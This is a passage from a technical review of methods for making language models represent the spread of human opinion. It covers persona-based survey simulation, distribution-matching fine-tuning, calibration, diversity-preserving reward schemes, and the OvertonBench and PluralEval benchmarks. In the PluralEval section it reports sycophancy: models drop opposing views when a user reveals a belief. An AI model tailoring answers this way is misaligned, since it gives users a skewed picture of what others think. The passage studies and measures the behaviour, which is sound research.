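p_model(y) − p(y) = Σ w_g [p_model(y | g) − p(y | g)]

This is zero only if every group is right or the groups' errors cancel out, as in the earlier example of two groups with opposite views.

To test the effect of better weights, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions once as each of 100 personas, drawn to match the US public on race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the survey results. When the researchers replaced the personas with descriptions of people who had actually answered each question, the distance was 0.48, which is not a significant difference. When GPT-4o instead stated a single distribution for each question, without personas, the distance was 0.22. Even on the 25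 questions where its stated distributions were worst, they had less error than the personas (0.34 against 0.49).

A simulation that follows individual people still needs an answer from each of them. For this, Jang and colleagues randomly vary the order of the options, the wording of the question and the place of the persona in the prompt. This takes no extra requests, and it reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. Almost any added variation would reduce the distance for a model whose answers are too concentrated, so they also checked whether the new variation matched real differences between groups. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans tracked the real gap more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. Random changes to spaces and punctuation did not have this benefit.

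### Do personas caricature people?

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that the group distributions are wrong because of the training text. Writers rarely mention their own race or disability, so when a text names a group, its author may well be an outsider. A model that answers as a member of a group may therefore repeat what outsiders imagine about that group.

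Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people for studies covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some people answered open-ended questions as themselves, and others answered as they thought a member of another group would. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to compare both sets of answers with those of four chatbots from 2023, including GPT-4.

When asked what life is like for their group, personas of people with impaired vision gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24 combinations of chatbot and measure. The count was 16 for non-binary personas and 23 for White personas. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. The effect did not appear in tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive, because the personas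 hardly changed the answers.

Wang and colleagues' other main criticism is flattening, meaning that the answers lack the variety found within a group. They found this in the chatbots too, and blame the pre-training objective, which they say rewards the more likely text. This explanation is doubtful, because that objective favours matching the frequencies in the training text, so post-training is a more likely cause. Flattening itself is well supported. In Jang and colleagues' tests, for example, GPT-4o often repeated the same answer for the same persona.

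Wang and colleagues consider these faults especially harmful for groups that others have long spoken for, such as disabled people. They also object to the premise of identity prompts, that a person's identity explains their answers. They suggest describing people by behaviour or political orientation instead. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of group members, and raising the temperature added variety, but neither removed the problem.

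In some studies, simulated respondents have reproduced the results of human ones, which supports the use of personas. Wang and colleagues reply that those studies mostly compared population averages on multiple-choice questions, while their own examined what individuals wrote on topics where groups differ. Both sets of findings could be correct, because a persona method might estimate the share of car owners who choose C quite well and still give them reasons that no car owner would recognise. Such a method could suit a designer who needs only the share, but not one who plans to quote the simulated residents. Wang and colleagues accept simulated respondents for some uses, such as pilot studies and topics that would distress real participants.

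### Modular and Demographic Pluralism

Another reply to the charge of flattening is to generate several views for each group. Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that Feng, Sorensen and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses only one distribution over the answers for each community and averages these distributions with equal weights. It is not purely a prompting method, because each distribution comes from a model fine-tuned on that community's text.

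Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, replace the community models with prompts. The input is a survey question and a country, and the method needs no survey answers. It has these steps:

1. A language model chooses which of education, religion and ethnicity are relevant to the question. Age and gender are always included.
2. A program forms every combination of these traits and multiplies their shares in public statistics to get each group's weight. If 30% of a city's people were students and 30% were over 60, students over 60 would get a weight of 9%, far more than their real share. A language model therefore removes implausible groups, and the program rescales the remaining weights.
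3. For each group, a model writes a persona and then several different perspectives on the question that people with those traits might hold.
4. A model reads each perspective along with the question, and its first-token probabilities give a distribution over the answers.
5. The program averages the distributions within each group, then across groups.

Wu and colleagues tested this on GlobalOpinionQA (2,088 questions and 131 countries) and on VITAL, a subset about health and the environment. Mistral 7B wrote the personas and perspectives, and four models produced the answer distributions. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon distance (usually defined as the square root of the divergence) on GlobalOpinionQA.

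| Model | Country named in prompt | Modular Pluralism | Demographic, population weights | Demographic, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.288 | 0.287 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.275 | 0.267 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.275 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.284 | 0.276 |

Across both datasets, Demographic Pluralism reduced the distance by 8.4% to 26.4% compared with Modular Pluralism. It also had the lowest error on questions where more than 60% of people chose the same answer, so it doesn't simply flatten every distribution. Averaging many perspectives does spread probability out, which could explain a gain on divided questions.

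The comparison omits an important baseline, which is asking the model to state a country's percentages. Stated distributions were much more accurate than first-token probabilities in Meister and colleagues' tests, and much more accurate than pooled personas in Jang and colleagues' tests. Even if Demographic Pluralism is the best way to combine first-token probabilities, it may not be the best way to estimate a country's opinions. It also needs many more requests than a single stated distribution.

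The results support generating several perspectives per group. Wu and colleagues used individual survey records to work out the real answers of 79% of their groups. Using several perspectives per group instead of one reduced Qwen2.5's average distance from 0.38 to 0.27 for groups and from 0.31 to 0.21 for whole countries. In both cases, the totals for countries were more accurate than the results for groups. This could be because some of the groups' errors cancel out, but small groups also have noisier survey data. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the perspectives may still contain stereotypes and that the filter for implausible groups may remove real minorities. Using a larger model to write the perspectives made the results slightly worse on GlobalOpinionQA and clearly worse on VITAL.

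Equal weights did slightly better than population weights for all four models on GlobalOpinionQA. If the population weights and group distributions were accurate, the population-weighted average would match the country exactly, and equal weights could not do better. The population weights are rough because they treat traits such as age and education as independent. The group distributions also have errors, which Wu and colleagues found tended to be larger for groups with larger weights. Equal weights reduce the influence of those groups, which lowers the total error in this case, but they also count a group with 1% of the population as much as one with 20%. Wu and colleagues don't recommend equal weights as a general rule.

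## Training a model to match a target distribution

Prompting does not change a model's weights. A developer who can change them and has survey results can try to train the model so that its output distribution matches the spread of opinion in the survey, and ordinary samples follow it.

### A loss that rewards matching

Let P be the residents' shares (50/30/20) and Q the model's probabilities. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy:

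H(P, Q) = −Σ P(y) log Q(y)

It splits into two parts:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(y) log P(y) + KL(P‖Q)

The first part depends only on the residents' answers, so training can't change it. The second part is never negative and is zero only when Q equals P. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each answer exactly as often as the residents do. That minimum is 1.03 with natural logarithms, and the 88/7/5 model has a loss of 1.46.

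The gradient of the loss with respect to an answer's logit is Q(y) − P(y), which for the 88/7/5 model is 0.38 for A, −0.23 for B and −0.15 for C. Each training step therefore lowers A's logit and raises the other two, and the adjustments stop only when the model's distribution matches the residents'.

Training on the majority answer has the opposite effect. The target is then 100/0/0, and the rates become −0.12, 0.07 and 0.05, so training raises A's logit even though A is already too probable. The loss reaches its minimum only when A has all the probability. According to *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, many studies of simulated groups assume a single majority answer for each group, and a model trained on such data would learn to leave out every minority answer.

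The developer doesn't need to know the percentages in advance. Training on individual residents' answers gives the same loss on average, because half of the answers are A. But a model that sees a small set of answers many times can learn the peculiarities of the people who happened to be in the sample.

When answers run to several tokens, the developer can arrange them in a tree that branches wherever they diverge. Suppose people name something that protects them from the sun, and 40% say "umbrella", 30% "sun hat" and 30% "sunglasses". With one plausible division into tokens, the tree has two main branches:

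- "um" (40%), always followed by "brella"
- "sun" (60%), followed by "hat" half the time and "glasses" half the time

Multiplying the proportions along a branch recovers the original share, such as 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% for "sunglasses". A model that matches the proportions at every branching point matches the whole distribution, so the loss can be the sum of the cross-entropies at those points.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) uses a loss of this kind and multiplies the first token's part by 5, 10 or 20, because an error there affects everything that follows. The extra weight only affects which errors training corrects first when the model can't match everything. It doesn't move the minimum, since each branching point has its own best setting. The tree contains only one wording of each answer, so training takes probability away from synonyms such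 as "parasol".

### Results for a small model

Jo fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small post-trained model from Meta, on 70% of the 1,506 questions in OpinionQA and tested it on questions it had not seen. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the survey results.

| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned model, held-out questions | 0.13 |
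| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |

The last row needs the survey results for each test question, so it is not a usable method. Fine-tuning came close to its performance without them.

Using a single temperature for all questions achieves more than half of the gain, from 0.22 to 0.17. This means much of the error that fine-tuning corrected came from the model putting too much probability on a few answers. The rest of the gain must come from something that differs between questions, such as which answer people favour. Jo split the questions at random, so many held-out questions probably closely resemble questions in the training set. The comparison also leaves out stated distributions, which were the most accurate method in several earlier studies.

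Matching the distribution of open-ended answers was harder. In the game show *Family Feud*, contestants guess how 100 people answered questions such as "Besides books, name something people read." Jo trained the same model on 10% of 8,714 such questions, then drew 100 answers to each test question and grouped those with similar meanings. The average total variation distance fell from 0.74 to 0.67 on new questions and to 0.60 on the training questions. On 20% of new questions, the fine-tuned model gave no answer that any respondent had given, compared with 30% for the original model.

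In another experiment, Jo trained on one survey topic at a time and tested on the others. Nearly every combination improved, with the largest gains from COVID-19 to trust in institutions, from politics to trust, and from technology companies to the culture around technology. Jo attributes this pattern to links between the topics. Those links may explain the largest gains, but a model that has only learned to spread out its answers would improve on almost any topic. Applying the single best temperature before measuring transfer would separate the two effects.

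The side effects are hard to predict. Training on the opinion questions reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, while training on *Family Feud* increased it. Jo suggests that practice with opinion questions made the model less certain about answer letters in general. The *Family Feud* model lost much of its creative ability. It left about one story in three unfinished, and its jokes typically stopped before the punchline. For example, it would write the question of why the scarecrow won an award but not the answer. Training on answers of a few words probably taught it to stop early.

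### Too narrow and too varied

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four post-trained models, of 2 to 4 billion weights each, on individual answers to three large surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group, and the model predicted one member's answer. They tracked the ratio, described earlier, of model agreement to human agreement, which is above 1 when a model's answers vary less than people's.

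Fine-tuning on small amounts of data sometimes moved the median ratio further from 1. Qwen3.5-2B started with a median ratio of 0.99 on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults. The ratio rose to 2.22 early in fine-tuning and returned to 0.99 only with much more data. With more than about 3,000 answers, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model and survey. On the programming problems, fine-tuning moved all four models towards the human level, whether they started above or below it.

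A model's answers can vary as much as people's and still have a different distribution. Before fine-tuning, the median total variation distance from people's answers was at least 0.32 for every model and survey, including the model whose ratio was 0.99. After training on all the data, the median was between 0.06 and 0.11.

Those distances were measured partly against people whose answers the models had trained on. For respondents whom Skobelev and colleagues had held out entirely, the median distance fell from a range of 0.38–0.80 to 0.19–0.28. Much of the remaining distance could be sampling noise, because some groups had only five held-out respondents. Even a perfect model of a population split 50/30/20 would be about 0.25 away, on average, from the answers of five people.

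### Spectrum Tuning

A model trained on one survey may learn only that survey. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a model on many distributions at once, so that it learns to match whatever distribution a prompt describes. The training collection contains over 90 tasks from more than 40 sources, including opinion surveys, ratings by individual people, poems in a fixed form and draws from random-number distributions.

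Each training text describes a source, then lists outputs from it in random order, such as one person's answers to a series of questions. The loss covers only the outputs. When the model predicts the first output, it can use only the description, so the best prediction gives each possible output the right probability for that description. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones, for example to infer that the person is religious.

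Sorensen and colleagues trained three base models for one pass through the data and tested them on datasets from sources they had not used in training. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence on GlobalOpinionQA, calculated from the probabilities of the listed answers.

| Model | Base | Ordinary post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
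| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning did better than the base model in 10 comparisons, about equally well in 10 and worse in one. The divergences understate its practical advantage because they rescale the probabilities of the listed answers to sum to 1, which ignores any probability placed on invalid answers. The base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, so a survey designer would have to discard about half of their samples. The spectrum-tuned models put more than 90% on valid answers.

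The method also affected predictions about individuals. In one test, the models received some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and predicted the next one. Gemma was right about 42% of the time both before and after Spectrum Tuning, and 40% of the time with ordinary post-training. But with ordinary post-training, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point after Spectrum Tuning.

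Sorensen and colleagues also varied the loss and the training data. When they computed the loss only on the last output, the average divergence was 0.103, worse than the base models' 0.083. Computing it only on the first output gave 0.067, about the same as the full method's 0.069. The ability to match a described population therefore seems to come mainly from training to predict without examples. Training on 3,900 texts from exam-like tasks gave a divergence of 0.111, and training on the same number of texts from the new collection gave 0.086. Only the full set of 38,800 texts improved on the base models.

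Spectrum-tuned models score about the same as base models on general benchmarks and lower than ordinary assistants, and they often fail to follow instructions such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues say that giving the best single answer and matching a distribution might conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each.

### Correcting the distribution afterwards

A survey designer without access to the weights can correct the model's distribution after the model has produced it. In an example from *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, a model assigns 60%, 20%, 20% and 0% to four answers about trust in doctors, while people's answers split 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%. The method pairs the model's share with people's share for each answer (60 with 25, 20 with 50, and so on), does the same for other questions, and fits a regression that predicts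 people's share from the model's. For a new question, it applies the regression to each of the model's shares and rescales the results to sum to 100%.

The regression can correct for the fact that the model's large shares tend to be too large, but it has to give the same corrected share to any two answers that have the same share in the model's distribution. In the example, two answers each have a share of 20%, although five times as many people chose one as the other.

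Across 15 models and 92 questions from three surveys, the correction raised the alignment score by an average of 16.3 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the gain came from distributions that scored poorly at first. For the five models in the main results, the score rose from 64.0 to 84.6 for distributions from repeated sampling and from 80.1 to 85.1 for stated distributions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stated distributions on OpinionQA scored 91.7 both before and after the correction.

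Between one and ten example distributions were often enough, which makes sense if the regression mostly learns how far to move shares towards the middle. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 combinations of model and method ended with exactly the same score, 80.3, although their starting scores ranged from 46.5 to 75.3. The most likely explanation is that the regression had stopped using the model's shares and returned nearly the same flat distribution for every question.

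Using the same correction for every group also helps some groups at the expense of others. The average score of the stated distributions rose from 69.7 to 81.1 for Central Africa but fell from 86.2 to 84.1 for Northern Europe, where the models had already done well. Fitting a separate correction for each group might avoid this, but nobody has tested it on these data.

### Keeping several good answers probable

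All these methods need people's answers, but reinforcement learning needs only a reward. Several researchers have changed the reward so that training doesn't teach the model to give only one good response.

#### MARA

At the optimum of ordinary training with a KL penalty, a response's probability is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β), where π_ref is the reference model, R the reward and β the strength of the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues choose a threshold for good responses and an anchor z, which is the good response with the highest reference probability. Each good response then gets a new reward:

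R̄(y) = R(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

Responses below the threshold keep their original reward. Putting the new reward into the formula for the optimum cancels π_ref(y) and leaves π_ref(z) exp(R(z)/β), which is the same for every good response. GX-Chen and colleagues call the method mode anchored reward augmentation, or MARA.

In the earlier example, with a β of 0.05, an extra reward of 0.1 for A changed the split among A, B and C from 50/30/20 to 88/7/5. If the reward is 1 for A and 0.9 for B and C, and the threshold is 0.9, MARA leaves A's reward at 1 and raises B's to 1.026 and C's to 1.046. The optimum is then an even three-way split.

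In the experiment where a small model had to output 1 or 2, nearly all ordinary runs collapsed to one number, but many MARA runs ended close to an even split. The improvement was smaller with real chat prompts. A judging model sorted the responses to each prompt into groups that differ in substance. The average number of groups was 4.0 with ordinary GRPO training and 4.1 or 4.6 with MARA, depending on the direction of the KL penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. Embedding distance didn't improve, but a reward model not used in training scored the MARA responses higher.

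MARA equalises probability across the responses that pass the threshold, not across the views they express. If ten wordings of view A and one wording of view C pass, A gets ten times as much probability as C.

#### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues blame collapse on the fact that frequent outcomes get more updates, and they cancel this effect by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. Without a KL penalty, training then settles where probability is proportional to reward:

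pᵢ = rᵢ / Σⱼ rⱼ

With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.9, this gives 36/32/32.

In practice the algorithm estimates the probabilities from a group of samples. If 14 of 16 samples favour A, one favours B and one favours C, the estimates are 0.875, 0.0625 and 0.0625. Dividing a reward of 1 by these gives 1.14 for each sample of A and 16 for each of the others. Rewards as large as 16 make training unstable, so the algorithm sets a minimum for the estimates. With a minimum of 0.2, the single samples of B and C each receive a reward of 5.

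Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid solutions. The table shows the share of valid solutions that appeared in the trained model's samples.

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules | 10% | 61% |

The method is useful for opinions because it works on outcomes, so a developer could define each view as an outcome and count all its wordings together. But someone would then have to sort every sample into a view. The method also can't boost an answer that never appears in the samples, so it has to start before collapse is complete. Making probability proportional to reward can also give bad answers too much probability in total. If A, B and C each earn a reward of 1 and thirty nonsensical answers each earn 0.1, the nonsensical answers together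 get half the probability.

#### Mode-conditioned training

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which trains one model to answer differently depending on a numbered role in the prompt, such as "You are role 3", with no description of the role. During training, the model answers each request in six roles, and each response gets a bonus that increases with its embedding distance from the most similar of the other five.

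To earn that bonus, a response must also pass a quality threshold based on five responses from the original model. When training did not reward quality, the answers became varied but useless. If the user leaves the role out, the model answers as usual.

When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades before training and 40 afterwards. With written reasoning turned off, the average embedding distance on four sets of open-ended tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.42. The gains were very uneven, and on proposals for future scientific papers the distance rose only from 0.16 to 0.18. With reasoning turned on, diversity rose even more, but quality on one of the creative benchmarks fell from 4.9 to 3.4.

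MoDA also raised average accuracy on seven general benchmarks, by 10.3 percentage points without reasoning and 1.0 with it. The larger gain may come partly from better answer formatting rather than added knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the other untrained models tested, scored 16% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the scores seem to depend partly on whether a model puts its answer in the expected format.

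Rewarding distance between texts can also reward superficial differences. When asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. After training, the six roles named six different books, but four had similar titles (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*). On the street question, all six roles could favour A and still get the bonus by giving different reasons.

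### Equal shares and population shares

The methods have different target distributions. The table shows each target for the street question, using the same rewards and reference model as the MARA example.

| Training | A | B | C | Distance from residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on all shares | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 |
| Cross-entropy on the majority answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward with KL penalty | 88% | 7% | 5% | 0.38 |
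| MARA | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.17 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 36% | 32% | 32% | 0.14 |

MARA and inverse probability scaling come fairly close to the residents' distribution here only because the residents are fairly evenly divided. If they split 90/6/4, an even split would be 0.57 away, while always giving the majority answer would be 0.10 away. Equal shares suit a chemist who wants every promising molecule, or a user who wants to see every reasonable position at least once, but they give a survey designer a false picture of how many people hold each position. The threshold also determines which views count as good, so a reward model that scores C slightly low could exclude it altogether.

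GX-Chen and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a form of distribution matching, and recommend choosing the target distribution deliberately. Under their formula, a reward of β log(P(y)/π_ref(y)) would make the residents' shares, P, the optimal output distribution. But if a developer knows P, it is simpler to train on it directly with cross-entropy. If nobody has measured the shares, adjusting the reward can't supply them.

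### New questions, populations and larger models

There is fairly good evidence that training transfers to new questions that resemble the training questions. Jo shows this within one survey series, and Spectrum Tuning extends it to datasets from new sources, though the gain over base models is small there.

There is less evidence about new populations. Skobelev and colleagues tested on held-out respondents who came from the same kinds of demographic group as the training respondents and answered the same surveys, so the results don't show what a model would do with an unfamiliar group. Supervised calibration did worse in some regions, which suggests that a correction learned from everyone can be wrong for a particular group. Opinions also change, so a model that matches one year's survey may need new data a few years later.

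None of these studies trained a model with more than 14 billion weights, so almost nothing is known about how well this training works on larger ones. The largest model, Qwen3 14B, gained the least from Spectrum Tuning. Its average divergence over the seven datasets fell only from 0.075 to 0.073, while Gemma 3 12B's fell from 0.083 to 0.066 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.090 to 0.068. Three models from different families can't establish a trend with size, but these results give no reason to assume that larger models will gain more.

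Spectrum Tuning starts from a model's base weights, which outsiders usually can't get for the most capable commercial models. They can still correct the percentages these models state, but the better those percentages already are, the less correction can improve them.

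## Putting several views into one response

A model that matched the residents' 50/30/20 split exactly would still show each person who asked only one view. Half of them would read a case for expanding the car-free streets, with no sign that the other half had read something else. Wagner and Abend's main objection to sampling as a form of pluralism is that the variety exists only across many conversations. Each user sees just one, in which one view may be stated with full confidence and the others dismissed. They stress that the objection holds even if every view is legitimate.

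Their alternative is a single response that describes the disagreement. For the street question, it could report that about half of the residents want a broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want to keep current access. If the model knows these shares, every reader learns the full split, which sampling would show only across many readers' responses. Post-training already seems to push models towards such responses, as Lake and colleagues found with yes-or-no questions.

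### What a few samples show

A user could ask the same question several times. If the model's answers follow the residents' split, the chance that three answers include all three views is 6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 18%, where 6 is the number of orders in which A, B and C can appear. For the 88/7/5 model, the chance is about 2%.

| | 50/30/20 | 88/7/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three draws show all three views | 18% | 2% |
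| Three draws show only one view | 16% | 68% |
| Draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing C | 14 | 59 |

Few people will ask a question 14 times, let alone 59. They would also have to start a new conversation each time, because each answer in a conversation depends on the ones before it.

The objection doesn't apply when someone uses many outputs together. A survey designer who pilots a questionnaire on 100 simulated residents needs 100 individual answers. If every resident described all three opinions, the designer would have 100 copies of one summary and couldn't test whether people understand the answer options. Participants in a simulated public meeting also need individual views, because they have to disagree with each other.

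Researchers who study such uses measure the whole set of outputs. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), for example, extracts perspectives from book reviews and compares a set of generated reviews with the same number of human ones. Models differed considerably in how many perspectives they covered and in how much prompting changed the result.

Wu and Bodhwani make a related distinction between estimating what people believe and deciding how to act on it. A model that estimates public opinion should preserve the proportion of people who hold each view, while a tool for public deliberation may be designed to give neglected arguments more space. A product could do both, sampling for the survey designer and summarising for the resident who wants to understand the dispute.

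### How to measure coverage

To score a single response, researchers need a list of the views that it should contain. Let H be the set of views that people support and M the set of views in the response. Wu and Bodhwani define

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

where the bars count the views in a set. Suppose a response to the street question presents A, B and a proposal to ban cars from the whole city, which no resident supports. Its coverage is 2/3, because it omits C, and its validity is also 2/3. A response that listed ten positions, including A, B and C, would have full coverage but a validity of only 30%. Overton pluralism requires both numbers to be 1.

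The difficult part is deciding whether a response contains a view. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) used a classifier to judge how many values from an existing list each response reflected, across 3,132 situations. It also had five people and, separately, GPT-4 choose the more pluralistic response in each pair. These comparisons can rank two systems, but the better response may still omit most of the views people hold.

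### OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, let the people who hold a view decide whether a response represents it. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions on subjects such as gun control, religion and family. Each person answered three of them, so about 60 people answered each question. For every question, a participant

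1. wrote a short statement of their own opinion,
2. rated eight models' responses from 1 to 5 for how well each represented that opinion, and
3. voted to agree, disagree or stay neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

A clustering algorithm groups participants who voted alike, and each group counts as one view. The algorithm chooses the number of groups that separates the participants most cleanly. A response covers a view if the group's average rating is at least 4 ("mostly represented"). A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions.

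Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculate a version that weights each group by its size. They found six groups on gun control. A response that satisfied only the supporters of stricter laws (61% of participants) and one group with a mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33, if all groups counted equally, but 0.66 if they were weighted by size.

| | Groups count equally | Groups weighted by size |
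|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Only one group satisfied | 0.17 | 0.52 (largest group) |
| Best of the eight responses for each group | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The figure of 0.17 for a single group implies that a typical question had about six groups, so the average response satisfied a little over two of them. The models' scores ranged only from 0.35 to 0.41. DeepSeek V3 scored highest overall, but on the 15 political questions it scored lowest and OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest.

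On the weighted measure, every model except DeepSeek V3 scored below a hypothetical response that satisfied only the largest group, so models often failed to satisfy the majority. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings may be noisier in large groups, because people who share a view can disagree about whether a response represents it.

Group size is another possible explanation. The largest group had about 31 of the 60 people on average, leaving about six in each of the others. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 and a group's true average is 3.7, just below the threshold of 4. The average rating from a sample of six people would reach the threshold by chance about 27% of the time, compared with 8% for a sample of 31. Chance therefore helps the models more with small groups than with the majority. It also inflates the last row of the table, because each group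 has eight opportunities to rate a response highly.

### Neutrality and one-sided answers

A politically neutral response can still omit most views. The 15 political questions came from Model Slant, an earlier project in which people judged which of two responses leaned more towards Democrats or Republicans. For the seven models in both studies, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that more neutral models tended to have lower OvertonScores (correlation −0.41). They suggest that a model can seem neutral by giving one centrist or generic answer, while a model that sets out several positions may seem biased.

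Seven models are too few to establish this, since a correlation at least this strong would appear more than a third of the time even if neutrality and coverage were unrelated. The result does show that neutrality doesn't guarantee coverage. If opinion on an issue falls into six groups, a response that presents two sides fairly may leave out the other four. This matters because developers often aim for neutrality. Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote Meta's goal that its Llama 4 models should "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue". Meta reported that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, but Llama 3.3 had the higher OvertonScore on both the political and the general questions.

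The rating question could also explain the correlation, because it may favor one-sided answers. For example, a response to the street question that gives A, B and C equal space might get a 3.5 from supporters of each, because a third of the text expresses their view and the rest argues against it. A response that argues only for A might get a 5 from A's supporters and a 1 from everyone else.

| | A's supporters | B's supporters | C's supporters | OvertonScore | Weighted |
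|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced response | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| One-sided response | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The balanced response scores zero even though it contains every view. Real raters may be more generous, but o4-mini, the best performer on the political questions, fits this pattern. Model Slant ranks it as the second most slanted model, and in one of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' examples, about carbon emissions, its response represents only the majority's support for regulation. Poole-Dayan and colleagues plan to study what makes people feel represented, including the effects of length and hedging. Asking participants both whether a response includes their view and whether it takes their side could separate the two explanations.

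### PluralEval

Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, collect views from existing discussions instead of recruiting people. Their dataset contains about 1,200 threads from three Reddit forums, which cover economics, politics and personal conflicts where the writer asks who was in the wrong. The method, PluralEval, has four steps:

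1. A program breaks each comment into atomic opinions, each of which makes a single point.
2. It groups opinions that make the same point and summarises each group as one view.
3. The tested model writes a list of different opinions on the question, such as ten, in a single response.
4. A language model judges which of the crowd's views the response expresses.

Recall, which corresponds to coverage, is the share of the crowd's views that appear in the response, and precision, which corresponds to validity, is the share of the response's opinions that match a view in the crowd. Breaking comments up helps because a response can include some of a comment's arguments without the others.

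PluralEval prompts the model for a list of opinions, so it measures whether the model *can* list many views. OvertonBench measures whether the model does so when someone just asks the question. A model could do well on PluralEval and still give most users a one-sided answer.

Mundada and colleagues found that when the prompt revealed the user's belief, models covered fewer views, shifting towards that belief and dropping opposing opinions. This sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, also affected judgements of what other people think. In the forum on personal conflicts, GPT-4.1 identified the more popular of two opinions 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt, but 71.2% of the time when the prompt included a user's belief. A resident who mentions that they drive to work may therefore get a less complete account of the street dispute than one who doesn't, even though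 the driver probably has more need to hear the other side.

Coverage in PluralEval doesn't depend on how many people hold a view. When a reviewer objected to this, Mundada and colleagues replied that Overton pluralism, as researchers now use the term, gives every reasonable view equal weight. They separately test whether models know how popular each view is, measuring popularity by the total Reddit votes for the comments behind it. Votes show what a forum's readers like, so they are a poor substitute for a survey of the public.

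### How far to trust a model as judge

PluralEval uses a language model to decide whether a response expresses a view. When Mundada and colleagues checked 100 of these decisions against two human raters, the model agreed with people 80% of the time. In most of its errors, it accepted an opinion on the same topic that made a subtly different point. Mundada and colleagues argue that comparisons between models remain sound because this leniency applies to all of them.

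The absolute scores are less reliable. Suppose half of the 100 decisions were accepted matches and all 20 errors were matches the judge should have rejected. Then 40% of the accepted matches would be wrong, and a response with a measured recall of 50% would cover only about 30% of the views. The comparisons could also be skewed if some models write vaguer opinions, since a lenient judge is more likely to accept a vague opinion as a match for several views.

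*PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models overestimated how many distinct viewpoints a text contained and misread concessions. In the sentence "Car-free streets do cut pollution, but disabled residents need to park near home", the first half concedes a point to the other side. A judge that counts it as support for expanding car-free streets would credit the response with a view that it rejects.

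Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings, so that developers could test new models without a new human study. The prompt included a participant's written opinion and their ratings of other responses to the same question. On the political questions, the predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the participant's other ratings was nearly as accurate, with an error of 0.70.

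They also report a rank correlation of 0.88 between OvertonScores based on human ratings and those based on predicted ratings, and call the method a practical proxy for human judgement. However, they replaced only one model's ratings at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven, which leaves most of the ranking intact. Even putting the replaced model at a random rank would give an average correlation of about 0.84. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accounts for much of the disagreement because it ranked seventh with human ratings and first with predicted ones.

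The automated version is therefore a weak basis for choosing between models of similar quality. It might still detect large differences, but the eight models in this study were too similar to test that.

### Training a model to cover more views

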